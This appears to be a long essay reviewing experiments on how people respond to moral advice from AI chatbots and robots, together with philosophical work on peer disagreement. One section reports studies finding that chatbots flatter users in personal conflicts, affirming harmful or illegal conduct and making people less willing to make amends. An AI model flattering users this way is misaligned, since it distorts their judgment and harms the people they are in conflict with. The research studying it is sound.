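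Nyilasy and colleagues also think that people trust an AI checker because it has no ulterior motives. In the fifth experiment, 35% of those who read about the checking job gave this reason, compared with 18% of those who read about the deciding job. A direct test in the fourth experiment did not support this explanation. The researchers told some participants that the checker, human or AI, had put profit before ethics in the past. This should have removed the AI's advantage, but the advantage was almost the same with the warning (0.30 points) as without it (0.32). The warning did not fully work, since participants still suspected the human more than the AI, so the explanation may still be right.

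A different explanation is that people object less to a machine in a moral role if a human has already decided which norm comes first, as the patient had in the euthanasia cases. Here the company had already put workers' rights above profit, and the checker only had to enforce that priority.

How much this helps depends on the rules, because rules can also conflict. If a supplier breaks the labour code, but dropping that supplier would put hundreds of poor families out of work, someone has to decide whether the code allows an exception. An AI that strictly applies the code in such a case takes a side, even though its assigned job is only compliance.

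### Before and after reading the advice

Many of these studies asked people to judge a machine without showing them anything it had written. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested whether reading the advice changes that judgment. They took 20 dilemmas that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had answered in The Ethicist, his *New York Times* column, and had GPT-4 answer them too, with one of his replies as a style example. They randomly assigned 642 people to three conditions.

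| What participants saw | Preferred the human |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, labelled by source | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, unlabelled | 46.3% |

The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% suggests that much of the resistance to AI advice fades once people have read some. But the experiment compared different groups, so it doesn't show individuals changing their minds. The groups also answered different questions. The first group said whether they would rather receive advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT, while the others said which of two pieces of advice was more useful to the reader who had asked for it. Someone could find the AI's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a human next time.

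The lower two rows are easier to compare because both groups answered the same question. Labelling the sources raised the human's share by about seven points. The penalty for being a machine was therefore modest, as in Myers and Everett's studies.

Meincke and colleagues did not analyse whether participants agreed with the advice, and agreement could account for part of GPT-4's success. According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah attributes the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it found in its training. Advice close to the average view would contradict few readers, so its popularity would be weak evidence of how people treat a machine that disagrees with them. Persuasive advice, by contrast, may have won over some readers who had favoured another answer, but the experiment could not detect this because nobody recorded their views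 beforehand.

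## Whether people change their own judgment when a machine disagrees

Recording people's views before and after they read a machine's advice shows whether their answers change, but not why.

Suppose a woman thinks the repairman in the mine should divert the train, and a chatbot argues that he should leave the switch alone. The argument against killing may convince her, or she may defer, adopting the view because it came from the chatbot. She may also hold firm, or discount the chatbot's argument, giving it less weight than she would give the same words from a person.

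| Response | Does her judgment move? | Would it matter if the reasons were missing? | Would a human adviser move her more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced by the reasons | yes | yes | no |
| Defers | yes | no | only if she considers the human a better authority |
| Holds firm | no | no | no |
| Discounts the machine | less than the argument deserves in her eyes | perhaps | yes |

Experimenters can separate persuasion from deference by changing one thing at a time. They can keep the machine's recommendation but remove its reasons, or attribute the same words to a different adviser. They could also present a new case. Someone who was persuaded by the argument should apply it to the new case, while someone who deferred would have to ask the machine again. None of the experiments below includes that last test. People can also do some of both, and some change their answer when asked a second time,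 so a study ideally includes a group that receives no advice.

### Contradictory advice about the trolley

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Some answers favored the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and gave each participant one to read with either the switch or the footbridge dilemma. They attributed the answer to ChatGPT in half the conditions and to a human moral adviser in the other half.

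Participants accepted the sacrifice more often if they had read an argument for it, whichever dilemma they faced and whoever had supposedly written the argument. In the footbridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority's verdict. ChatGPT influenced people about as much as the human adviser did, although its influence may have been slightly weaker in the footbridge dilemma (p = 0.054).

Eighty percent of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but many must have been wrong. The arguments were randomly assigned, so if people could have set the advice aside, the two groups should have given similar reports of what they would have thought without it. Instead, those reports differed nearly as much as the actual judgments did. Participants estimated that only 67% of the others would have judged the same way without the advice.

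The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because Krügel and colleagues excluded everyone who could not say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They planned this beforehand, and it makes sense for studying people who took in the advice. But people who skimmed the advice and ignored it were probably among the 59% excluded, so the effect on everyone who saw it would be smaller. The experiment also did not record participants' views before they read the advice. Some may have had no settled opinion about trolleys and formed one while reading, in which case the advice may have influenced them, but they did not change their minds after a disagreement.

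### Trusting the human more, but following both

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) turned to everyday dilemmas in which a selfish option conflicts with a generous one. In one, somebody has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who would pay $300. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. The selfish advice described the higher price as a fair market opportunity that the uncle would understand, and the generous advice appealed to trust and integrity.

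In Study 1, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas with advice from either ChatGPT or "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". They marked what should happen on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous). Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read generous advice. This gap did not differ reliably between the two advisers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable and, when the advice was generous, more trustworthy.

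The margin of error on the difference between the human's and the machine's influence is about 11 points, nearly as large as the influence itself, so the result does not establish that they were equally persuasive. It fits the trolley experiment, though, and together they make it unlikely that people simply disregard moral advice because a machine gave it.

In Study 2, 490 participants first judged either the laptop case or one about a used car, along with some other dilemmas. They then tried AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either useful or useless. The useless version told someone whose teammates were not doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. Participants rated the quality of its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful version. Both versions then gave the same prepared advice about the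 laptop or the car, and participants judged the case again.

| Average change on the 100-point slider | Generous advice | Selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| After useful earlier answers | 6.2 towards generous | 17.6 towards selfish |
| After absurd earlier answers | 11.5 towards generous | 17.6 towards selfish |

These changes are derived from the published statistical model. A poor record did not reliably reduce the adviser's influence, which is evidence against ordinary deference, where people follow a source because it has earned their confidence. But the test's margin of error was about 10 points, so it could have missed a modest effect.

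Advice may also be unusually persuasive in these dilemmas. Landes and colleagues chose them because GPT-4o's advice had influenced people in Study 1, where it had a statistically significant effect in only three of the six cases. We should expect advice to influence people less in an average everyday dilemma.

In experiments described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend*, participants made moral judgments with the help of a voice agent, such as what to do when a restaurant has undercharged them. They liked a humanlike agent better than a robotic one but followed the robotic one more. Scott-Sharoni, who ran the experiments, attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people.

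### Good reasons, no reasons and fortune-telling squirrels

If the record doesn't matter, the arguments might, so Study 3 varied them. Its 663 participants used the useful version of AdviceAI, which then always recommended the selfish option. After the recommendation, a third of them read the same reasons as before. Another third read a neutral restatement of the dilemma, of about the same length, instead of reasons. The rest read absurd arguments that laptops can become sentient and feel unappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

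People who read the recommendation without reasons moved 6.9 points towards the selfish option. Those who read good reasons moved about 10 points, an estimate from the published averages that assumes the two groups were about equal in size. The difference was not statistically significant. People who read the absurd reasons moved 6.9 points away from the recommended option. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and treat it cautiously.

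They conclude that people check whether a reply seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks wrong, rather than weighing the reasons or relying on the adviser's reputation. On this account, AdviceAI's earlier nonsense did so little harm because its last answer was sensible. A further experiment, published by Krügel and colleagues in 2026 and summarised by Landes and colleagues, is consistent with this. In the one sacrificial dilemma it used, ChatGPT's advice was no more persuasive with a short justification than without one.

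However, a recommendation can prompt people to think of reasons themselves. Someone told to sell the laptop for more money, then reminded that a buyer has offered $300, already knows the main argument for doing so. If they reconsider and decide that $100 matters, the judgment is their own, even though the advice gave no reason. A better test of deference would use a recommendation whose reason is hard to guess. It would also need more people, because Study 3 was designed to detect differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation (8 to 9 points here) and could easily miss a 3-point difference.

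Participants who read good reasons agreed more than the others that the reasons had made them rethink their answer. If Landes and colleagues are right, people misjudge why they changed their minds, much as participants in the trolley experiment misjudged how much they had changed theirs.

### Disagreeing with six people or with one machine

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch tested conformity by placing a participant among actors who all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted the method to moral dilemmas. They randomly assigned 165 people to four groups, and each group judged 18 trolley-type dilemmas. In 12 of these, the scripted answers went against what most people in the study's setting would consider right.

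In the human group, each participant joined a video call with six actors who all gave the scripted answer. In two other groups, participants heard the scripted answer in a synthetic voice from what they believed was an autonomous AI, either alone or with a sentence or two of moral philosophy. Everyone answered aloud and then wrote an answer on a private form. The control group heard no one else's answers.

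| Group | Participants | Conformity score (lower means more conformity) | Written answer differed from spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six human actors | 41 | 1.12 | 56.2% |
| AI with reasons | 42 | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 41 | 1.56 | 0.8% |

On these scores, people conformed about as much to the AI that gave reasons as to the six actors. They conformed less to the AI that gave no reasons, by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with each of the other groups. The last column suggests that the actors and the AI influenced people in different ways. People who went along with the actors often gave a different answer in private, whereas people who heard the AI wrote down what they had said.

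The scores are hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues calculate them as distances from "predicted" answers taken from the control group, and treat a small distance as a sign of conformity. But they designed the scripted answers to oppose the control group's, so a participant whose answers were close to the control group's should have conformed less. Read literally, the scores would mean that the AI that gave no reasons had the most influence. They also describe the script as following moral rules rather than outcomes, but one of its sample messages recommends an option because it saves more lives.

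The interviews fit the published interpretation better than the literal one. Venerina and colleagues interviewed 20 people from each group that heard other answers and could use 57 of the recordings. They offer the quotations as illustrations, not as a systematic analysis. When the AI gave no reasons, people who noticed the disagreement tended to blame the AI. One reread the question in case they had misunderstood it, then decided that their own answer was more moral. Another said the AI "has not been fully trained yet".

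People who heard reasons described something closer to reconsideration. One had thought an option "categorically wrong" until the AI pointed out that everyone involved had been in the same position, so saving five might be right. This participant seems to have found the reason convincing. Another said the AI knew more about morality than they did, which sounds like deference. Both were in the same group, and we can't tell from the scores which response was more common.

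Participants in the human group described anxiety and fear of being judged. People feel less of this pressure from a machine. One participant who heard the AI's judgment without reasons said, "A crowd might judge me." However, the comparison is uneven because it is between one machine and six people who agreed with one another. It does not show how participants would have responded to a single human who gave reasons.

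Giving reasons apparently increased the machine's influence here, but not in the experiments by Landes and colleagues or the 2026 follow-up by Krügel and colleagues. The idea of a "good enough" check could fit both results. A suggestion to sell a laptop to the higher bidder needs no defence, but an answer that most people find immoral looks like a malfunction unless it comes with a reason. Nobody has tested this by varying both how shocking the recommendation is and whether it comes with reasons.

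### When people can argue back

People can reply to advice in a conversation but not when they only read it, and they may reply differently to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, which opposed each participant's initial position, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their views more.

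According to Tomaino, people see little point in arguing with something that cannot change its mind. In pilot studies, many participants said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded. People who don't argue back don't rehearse the case for their own side, so an AI could influence them even if they neither find its reasons convincing nor respect it as an adviser.

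People may also be less suspicious of a machine's motives. *How AI sources can increase openness opposing views* reports four studies in which 2,061 people received messages that opposed their views on potentially polarising issues. They thought AI sources were less biased and less intent on persuading them than human sources, and they were more receptive to messages from AI. The evidence that AI sources also changed their attitudes was preliminary.

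In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot dispute each person's moral ratings. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then talked about some of the cases with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue for a lower rating if theirs was above the midpoint and a higher one if it was below. For other cases, a second chatbot discussed only subjects unrelated to morality.

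| Average immorality rating, 1 to 9 | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot avoided morality (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The effect was still there after two weeks, which is unusual in this field. Teng and colleagues say it grew stronger, but the ratings did not change reliably between the end of the conversation and the follow-up.

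The design has a weakness, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Someone who gives an unusually low rating one day will tend to give a higher one next time even without persuasion, and unusually high ratings will tend to fall. The neutral cases don't reveal this drift, because they include both low and high ratings and the changes cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Comparing each disputed case with a neutral case that started from the same rating would be more convincing.

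Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, because a person can notice that someone is arguing against them and still like that person, or find them no more convincing than a pleasant companion who wasn't arguing for anything.

### Cadets who refused the robot's advice

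People in these experiments had known the machine for an hour at most. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and analyse threats in simulated missions. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21.

Afterwards the cadets faced a dilemma about a war, with five options. They ranged from the deaths of all the soldiers and no civilians (about 6 million people) to the deaths of all the civilians and no soldiers (about 4 million). The other options divided the deaths between the two groups. After the cadets chose, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and they chose again. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and they chose a third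 time.

The advice to minimise total deaths changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets who had a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 who had a human one. These shares are almost identical, but with so few cadets the true difference could be as large as about 25 percentage points in either direction. The median choice moved only from the second option to the third, although the assistant had recommended the fifth.

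About half the cadets therefore kept their original judgment, and many of them wrote that soldiers, unlike civilians, had signed up to fight. Some compromised, including one who did so because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". Several who had worked with the robot questioned whether it was fit to advise them. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. One cadet called the human assistant an idiot, but nobody questioned his capacity for moral reasoning.

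When the assistant reversed its advice, 28 of the 30 cadets who had followed it changed their choice again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original choice. About six cadets who had ignored the earlier advice changed their choice this time, also towards sparing civilians. By the end, about a third of all cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less protective.

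Cadets who had been convinced that minimizing deaths matters most should have resisted more when the assistant reversed its advice. They quickly switched back, which suggests that the earlier advice had not changed their convictions much. Yet hardly any of them said they were just following the assistant, and Tossell and colleagues think each piece of advice drew attention to one consideration. Because the setting was military, some cadets may also have treated the advice as an instruction. One wrote of following the assistant's "request", as if it had set the objective for an exercise. No group answered three times without advice, so we don't know how many cadets would have changed their choices anyway.

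#### Disagreeing with whatever sounds like a machine

The cadets' remarks suggest that some people discount moral advice because it comes from a machine. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) looked for this bias in *A moral Turing test*, where readers weren't told who had written each text. They collected answers to 60 scenarios, with short justifications, from 30 people and two early GPT-3.5-family models. Another 153 people read the answers, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it.

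Readers correctly guessed whether a person or an AI had written an answer 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. They agreed with an answer less if they believed an AI had written it, regardless of who actually had. The gap was about 0.3 standard deviations for impersonal dilemmas such as the switch and 0.5 for personal ones such as the footbridge. But when Garcia and colleagues compared answers by their true source, readers preferred the models' answers on personal dilemmas.

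Readers formed their own beliefs about whether a moral judgment came from a machine, so those beliefs may be a result of rejecting the judgment rather than the cause. A reader who dislikes an answer may decide that only a machine could have written it. Readers did tend to reject arguments that weighed costs and benefits, and Garcia and colleagues think this may be because people expect such arguments from an AI.

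An earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, reduced one side of this problem by having people rate moral texts before they learned that a computer had written some of them. To settle the direction of influence, though, researchers have to assign the labels at random. Landes and colleagues did this, as did Krügel and colleagues in 2023, and the label barely affected how far people changed their own judgments. The bias in the moral Turing test therefore probably arises at least partly because people attribute to machines the judgments they already reject. The bias also concerns agreement with a text, and people can agree with a text less without changing their own view.

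### Chatbots that take the user's side

Most chatbots disagree with their users less often than these experiments suggest. Stanford (2026) reports that they are overly agreeable, or *sycophantic*, when people ask for advice about personal conflicts, and often affirm harmful or illegal conduct.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such agreement affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. After a single interaction with an agreeable AI, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to take responsibility for the conflict or repair it. The radio station WRVO (2026) reports that they were 25% more convinced and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than people whose AI did not affirm them. Knowing that the reply came from an AI did not protect people from these effects,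 according to The Decoder.

These percentages compare two chatbots, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from the agreeable one strengthening people's views and how much from the other weakening them. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of medical self-diagnosis, measured the effects of agreement and disagreement separately. Participants' confidence rose by 0.96 points on the study's scale when an AI agreed with their diagnosis and fell by only 0.09 points when it disagreed. Nobody has shown that moral confidence works the same way, but if it does, most of the effect in personal conflicts would come from the agreement.

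Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the agreeable chatbots more and preferred them, even though these chatbots had distorted their judgment. This gives companies a reason to keep chatbots agreeable. In Park's study, by contrast, many people chose an adviser whose decision opposed the one their values seemed to favour. However, Park's dilemmas were about other people, and it is easier to hear that a stranger should skip a party than to be told that you owe your sister an apology.

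The preference for agreement may depend on the task. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday topics with more and less sycophantic versions of a chatbot. Ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ reliably between an ordinary chatbot and either of two sycophantic versions. Participants' confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, but the increase did not differ reliably between versions. Perhaps any conversation about a topic makes people surer of what they think, or an ordinary chatbot is already agreeable enough.

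### What could reconcile the results

The findings seem to conflict. Readers followed a chatbot that had just recommended interpretive dance, half of a group of cadets refused a robot they had worked with for months, and people said they disagreed with whatever they thought a machine had written.

One obvious difference is the topic, and researchers have partly tested its effect. ChatGPT's advice changed people's judgments of the footbridge dilemma, so advice can influence people even when lives are at stake. But topics differ even within a single experiment, as the six dilemmas in Study 1 show, and no study has used one method to compare everyday choices, sacrificial choices and contested social issues. Results about laptops and exercise times may generalize poorly to abortion, because people have often heard the arguments about it many times and may share their position with family and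 friends.

Strength of conviction probably explains part of that difference. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* notes earlier findings that people discount advice when they are confident in their own ability to decide. The main results of the moral experiments average together people who were certain and people who were undecided. In Teng's study, people who had strongly condemned an act moved by half a point, while those who had mildly condemned it moved by more than one. This fits the idea that strong views are harder to change, but the two figures come from different acts and partly different people, and the possible drift towards the middle affects both.

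A machine sometimes influences people more than a human does and sometimes only as much, and the difference may depend on whether people can reply. In the experiments by Landes and by Krügel, participants read a fixed text, so a reluctance to argue with machines could not affect the outcome. In Tomaino's, participants could reply, and the machine had more influence than the human. A study could test this explanation by giving people the same moral advice either as a text or in a conversation, and labelling it as coming from either a human or a machine.

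There is better evidence that the choice of measure matters. In Study 1, people gave the philosopher higher trust ratings than ChatGPT but followed him no more reliably. In the conformity study, spoken answers differed from private ones. In the self-diagnosis study, participants changed their choices far more after the AI contradicted them than after it agreed, although their confidence barely fell. Someone who switches to the machine's answer may feel as sure of it as they did of their old one, so steady confidence doesn't show that they kept their original answer.

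People may move toward a machine's moral judgment and still disagree with it. In Study 3, participants who were given good reasons or none averaged 25 on the scale from −50 to 50 before AdviceAI recommended selling the laptop or the car for personal gain, and 17 afterwards. The advice had moved them, but the average was still on the generous side, so many of them presumably still put the promise ahead of the money. The cadets' median choice likewise stayed two options away from the one the assistant had recommended. Researchers who count any movement of the slider will conclude that machines change people's moral judgments, but if they counted only people who switched sides, they could conclude from the same answers that most held firm.

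## What a moral disagreement with a machine is evidence of

Someone who changes her answer after a chatbot disagrees with her may be sensibly humble or too easily influenced. Experiments can record the change, but whether it was justified depends on what the disagreement gave her reason to believe.

The woman would divert the train in the mine, but a robot leaves it on its track. She could interpret their disagreement in four ways: she is mistaken, the robot is mistaken, both priorities are reasonable, or one priority suits a human and another suits a machine.

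When a person disagrees with a machine about a moral question, evidence that she is mistaken might come from a fact she overlooked or from another of her verdicts that conflicts with this one. A personal stake would also count against her judgment. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the philosopher Sarah McGrath recalls Montaigne's advice that people in a quarrel ask a passing stranger who is being unfair. A robot with no friends among the people affected might serve as the stranger, but a chatbot that tends to agree with whoever is asking would not.

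The robot is probably a poor judge if its answer depends on something that cannot matter, such as which option the question mentions first. She can test for this without deciding whether killing one person is worse than letting four die. Finding such a dependence doesn't prove that the robot's answer is wrong, because a faulty process sometimes produces a correct answer.

The case that both priorities are reasonable is strongest when the two sides agree on the facts, acknowledge both norms and still disagree after considering each other's arguments. Division among well-informed people is also evidence that both are reasonable, but it isn't conclusive, since people were once divided over slavery.

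The woman would need a morally relevant difference between humans and machines to argue that different priorities suit them. A repairman has seconds to decide and must live with having killed a colleague, while the robot's makers can choose its rule years in advance, and the same rule may govern every robot they sell. The experiments on separate standards show that some people judge humans and machines differently, but not whether they are right to. If they are, the woman could be correct that the repairman should divert the train, and the robot could still be correct to leave it alone.

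### When two equally good judges disagree

Philosophers have asked how far you should change your mind when someone as competent as you, with the same evidence, reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) imagines two friends judging a horse race. You are confident that Horse A won, and your friend is equally confident that Horse B did. Beforehand you regarded your friend as an *epistemic peer*, which for Elga means you thought you were both equally likely to be right if you disagreed. Elga defends the equal weight view, which holds that you should now be only 50% confident in your answer, even if you saw the finish correctly.

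Suppose instead that you could reasonably remain 70% confident. Each disagreement would then be some evidence that you are the better judge. After a long series of races, you would be almost certain of this without ever learning who won. Elga considers this absurd, because you would have reached that conclusion just by grading your friend's answers against your own.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues for a similar view using the example of a restaurant bill. Five people agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. You work out in your head that each share is $43, while a friend with an equally good record gets $45. Christensen thinks you should consider the two answers about equally likely. His general principle is that you should judge which of you has probably made a mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute.

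You can still dismiss some answers. If your friend had said your share was $450, more than the whole bill, you could reject that answer because checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and your friend evidently hadn't done it. By the same principle, the woman can argue that the robot is a poor judge if it changes its answer when someone swaps the options, but she can't infer this from the fact that it left the switch alone.

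Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view considers only the two opinions and ignores the original evidence. Suppose the evidence warrants a confidence of 0.7 in some claim. You judge it correctly, but a peer mistakenly arrives at 0.3. If you average the two, you end up at 0.5, just as you would if the evidence had favoured neither side. On Kelly's *total evidence view*, the evidence and the opinions both count, so you should end up somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7.

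Kelly thinks you should take a peer's disagreement into account. In Kelly's example, a mathematician proves a famous conjecture, but one colleague after another independently examines the proof and calls it unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, even if the proof is valid, because people cannot be certain that they have reasoned well. The opinions of enough independent peers can outweigh the original evidence almost completely. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* defends a position close to Elga's against Kelly's objection.

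In the mine case, the original evidence is mostly the arguments for and against diverting the train. On Kelly's view, the woman may keep more of her confidence if those arguments really favour diverting. She can't tell from her feeling of certainty whether they do, because, as Kelly points out, bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning.

### A worked example with one right answer

Suppose the woman and the robot judge many dilemmas, each with two options and exactly one right answer. She is right 80% of the time and the robot 60%, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever only one of them is right. She is right and the robot wrong in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. So when they disagree, the probability that she is right is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%.

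She should still favour her own answer, but with less than the 80% confidence she had before. If the robot were also right 80% of the time, she would be right and the robot wrong in 16% of cases, and the reverse would happen in another 16%. The probability that she is right when they disagree would then be 50%, as on Elga's view.

The errors may not be independent, because language models learn from human writing and may share some human mistakes. Let q be the share of cases that both judges get wrong. With the original accuracies of 80% for the woman and 60% for the robot, she alone is right in 0.4 − q of cases and the robot alone is right in 0.2 − q. The probability that she is right when they disagree is therefore (0.4 − q) / (0.6 − 2q).

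| Both wrong (q) | How often they disagree | She is right when they disagree | She is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (independent errors) | 44% | 73% | 86% |
| 15% | 30% | 83% | 79% |
| 20% (the robot shares all her errors) | 20% | 100% | 75% |

The more errors the two judges share, the less often they disagree, and the more likely the better judge is to be right when they do. When q is 20%, the robot makes all her mistakes as well as some of its own, so any disagreement must be its mistake. Agreement also becomes less reassuring as they share more errors. In the lower two rows it should make her slightly less confident, because she was 80% likely to be right before she heard the robot's answer. If the two judges are equally reliable, the probability that she is right when they disagree stays at 50%, however many errors they share, unless they never disagree.

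Independence matters more when several machines contradict her. If five robots, each right 60% of the time, independently give the same opposing answer, the probability that she is right falls to about 35%. If all five run the same software and always answer alike, it stays at 73%. Kelly makes the same point about people. If a student believes something only because a teacher does, the student's belief adds no evidence beyond the teacher's. Someone who consults several chatbots trained on similar text probably gets fewer independent opinions than it seems.

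The percentages also have to fit the case. Elga argues you should consider how likely each judge is to be right in the circumstances of the disagreement, not how good each is overall. A robot that gets every easy dilemma right and half of the contested ones would have a good overall record, but it would do no better than a coin toss at the switch.

### When both priorities are reasonable

The calculation assumes that whenever the person and the machine disagree, one of them is wrong. If both rank the norms reasonably, their disagreement does not show that either made a mistake, and "right 80% of the time" has no clear meaning in such cases.

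The woman may be unsure whether one of the two rankings is mistaken or both are reasonable. Suppose that, knowing they disagree, she thinks these possibilities are equally likely. The 73% chance that the robot is the mistaken one then applies only if one of them is mistaken. Overall, there is about a 36% chance that the robot is mistaken, a 14% chance that she is, and a 50% chance that neither is.

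Christensen is suspicious of people who settle disagreements by declaring both sides reasonable. In one example, two doctors examine the same patient and consider two possible diagnoses. One gives more weight to simplicity and is 65% confident in the first diagnosis, while the other gives more weight to fit with the data and is 65% confident in the second. The treatment for the first diagnosis is excruciatingly painful. Christensen argues that the first doctor can't recommend it while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's opinion equally well.

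Kelly is more sympathetic to the idea that both sides can be reasonable. If two people have slightly different levels of confidence and both recognise that either level is reasonable, it seems wrong to insist that they change. Kelly suggests that a defender of equal weight should rule out such cases by adopting the *Uniqueness Thesis*, which holds that a body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence in a claim. Kelly considers this an extremely strong thesis.

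The doctors' disagreement might be testable, because the patient has a particular illness and one way of weighing the evidence could prove more accurate over many patients. There may be no comparable test for how the woman and the robot rank norms. Still, if the woman admits that leaving the train alone is just as reasonable, she needs more than her own preference to justify killing the man on the side rail. She could say that somebody has to choose, and that the choice between reasonable options belongs to whoever has the authority to make it. She and the robot would then need to settle who should decide, and neither can do that by showing that their own ranking is reasonable.

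### Who is a reliable judge in ethics?

Nobody can look up how often the woman or the robot is right about moral dilemmas. McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that you can check a weather app by going outside, and a cobbler by wearing the shoes, without being an expert on weather or shoemaking. But if a utilitarian and a Kantian philosopher disagree, you have to use your own moral judgment to decide which is more reliable. McGrath allows that ethics has some feedback, since unrest may be a sign that a society is unjust, but this evidence is much less direct.

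McGrath wrote in a 2008 paper that there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who gets moral questions right. She concluded that on hotly contested questions we have no more reason to suspect error in our opponents than in ourselves. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) quotes and criticises her paper. We lack such a check for machines too, but that doesn't make a machine anyone's peer, because not knowing which of two judges is better isn't evidence that they are equally good.

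Moral education does not replace a check on whether someone's moral judgments are reliable. Peter Singer proposed that a moral expert reasons logically, understands moral concepts, knows the main ethical theories, is well informed about the facts and has time to reflect. McGrath replies that an attentive undergraduate could meet these conditions, and that philosophers who meet them fully still disagree with one another. A language model can also discuss the main theories and list most of the considerations that philosophers raise. If McGrath is right, this ability is weak evidence that the model's verdicts are reliable.

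McGrath suggests that if you have often disagreed with someone and later come round to their view, you have some reason to think they are right about your current disagreements. This kind of track record works less well for a chatbot, because chatbots in the persuasion experiments moved people towards whichever side the researchers had chosen. If the woman comes round after talking to a chatbot, that may only show that the chatbot is persuasive. Her change of mind would be better evidence if it came later, from experience unrelated to the chatbot.

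#### Signs of error without a test of truth

King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that the key premise of McGrath's argument is poorly supported and probably false. In reply, McGrath accepts one of King's examples, that abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' judgment. They could see this without an agreed test of moral truth, because financial interests distort judgment about other matters too. Sherman concludes that we can sometimes tell that one side is more likely to be mistaken even if we cannot identify any moral experts.

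Consistency tests can provide similar evidence about a machine, but passing them only removes particular reasons for doubt, since it could be consistent and unbiased and still be wrong.

#### Judging a machine by its other answers

The woman might also consider what the robot thinks about related questions. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion, and also about whether humans have souls and whether rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion, however clever and well informed Beth is. If Ann set all of these questions aside, too little of her moral outlook would remain to give her any definite opinion of Beth's reliability. The equal weight view would then give no definite answer about how far she should move toward Beth's view.

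On this account, the woman should be more troubled by a robot that shares most of her moral views and disagrees with her only about the switch than by one that disagrees with her about everything. Elga considers the objection that the account encourages people to listen only to those who already agree with them. He replies that everyone should consider opposing arguments with an open mind, and that the dispute is only about how much weight the fact of disagreement deserves by itself.

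If she knows nothing about the robot's other views, she has little basis for rating its judgment. With a human stranger, she could appeal to an argument by the philosopher Richard Foley, which Christensen discusses. Foley holds that if you trust your own faculties, you have some reason to trust other people's, because theirs are similar. This applies to a robot only to the extent that it judges as she does, which she can't tell from a single choice.

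### Learning from a machine without deferring to it

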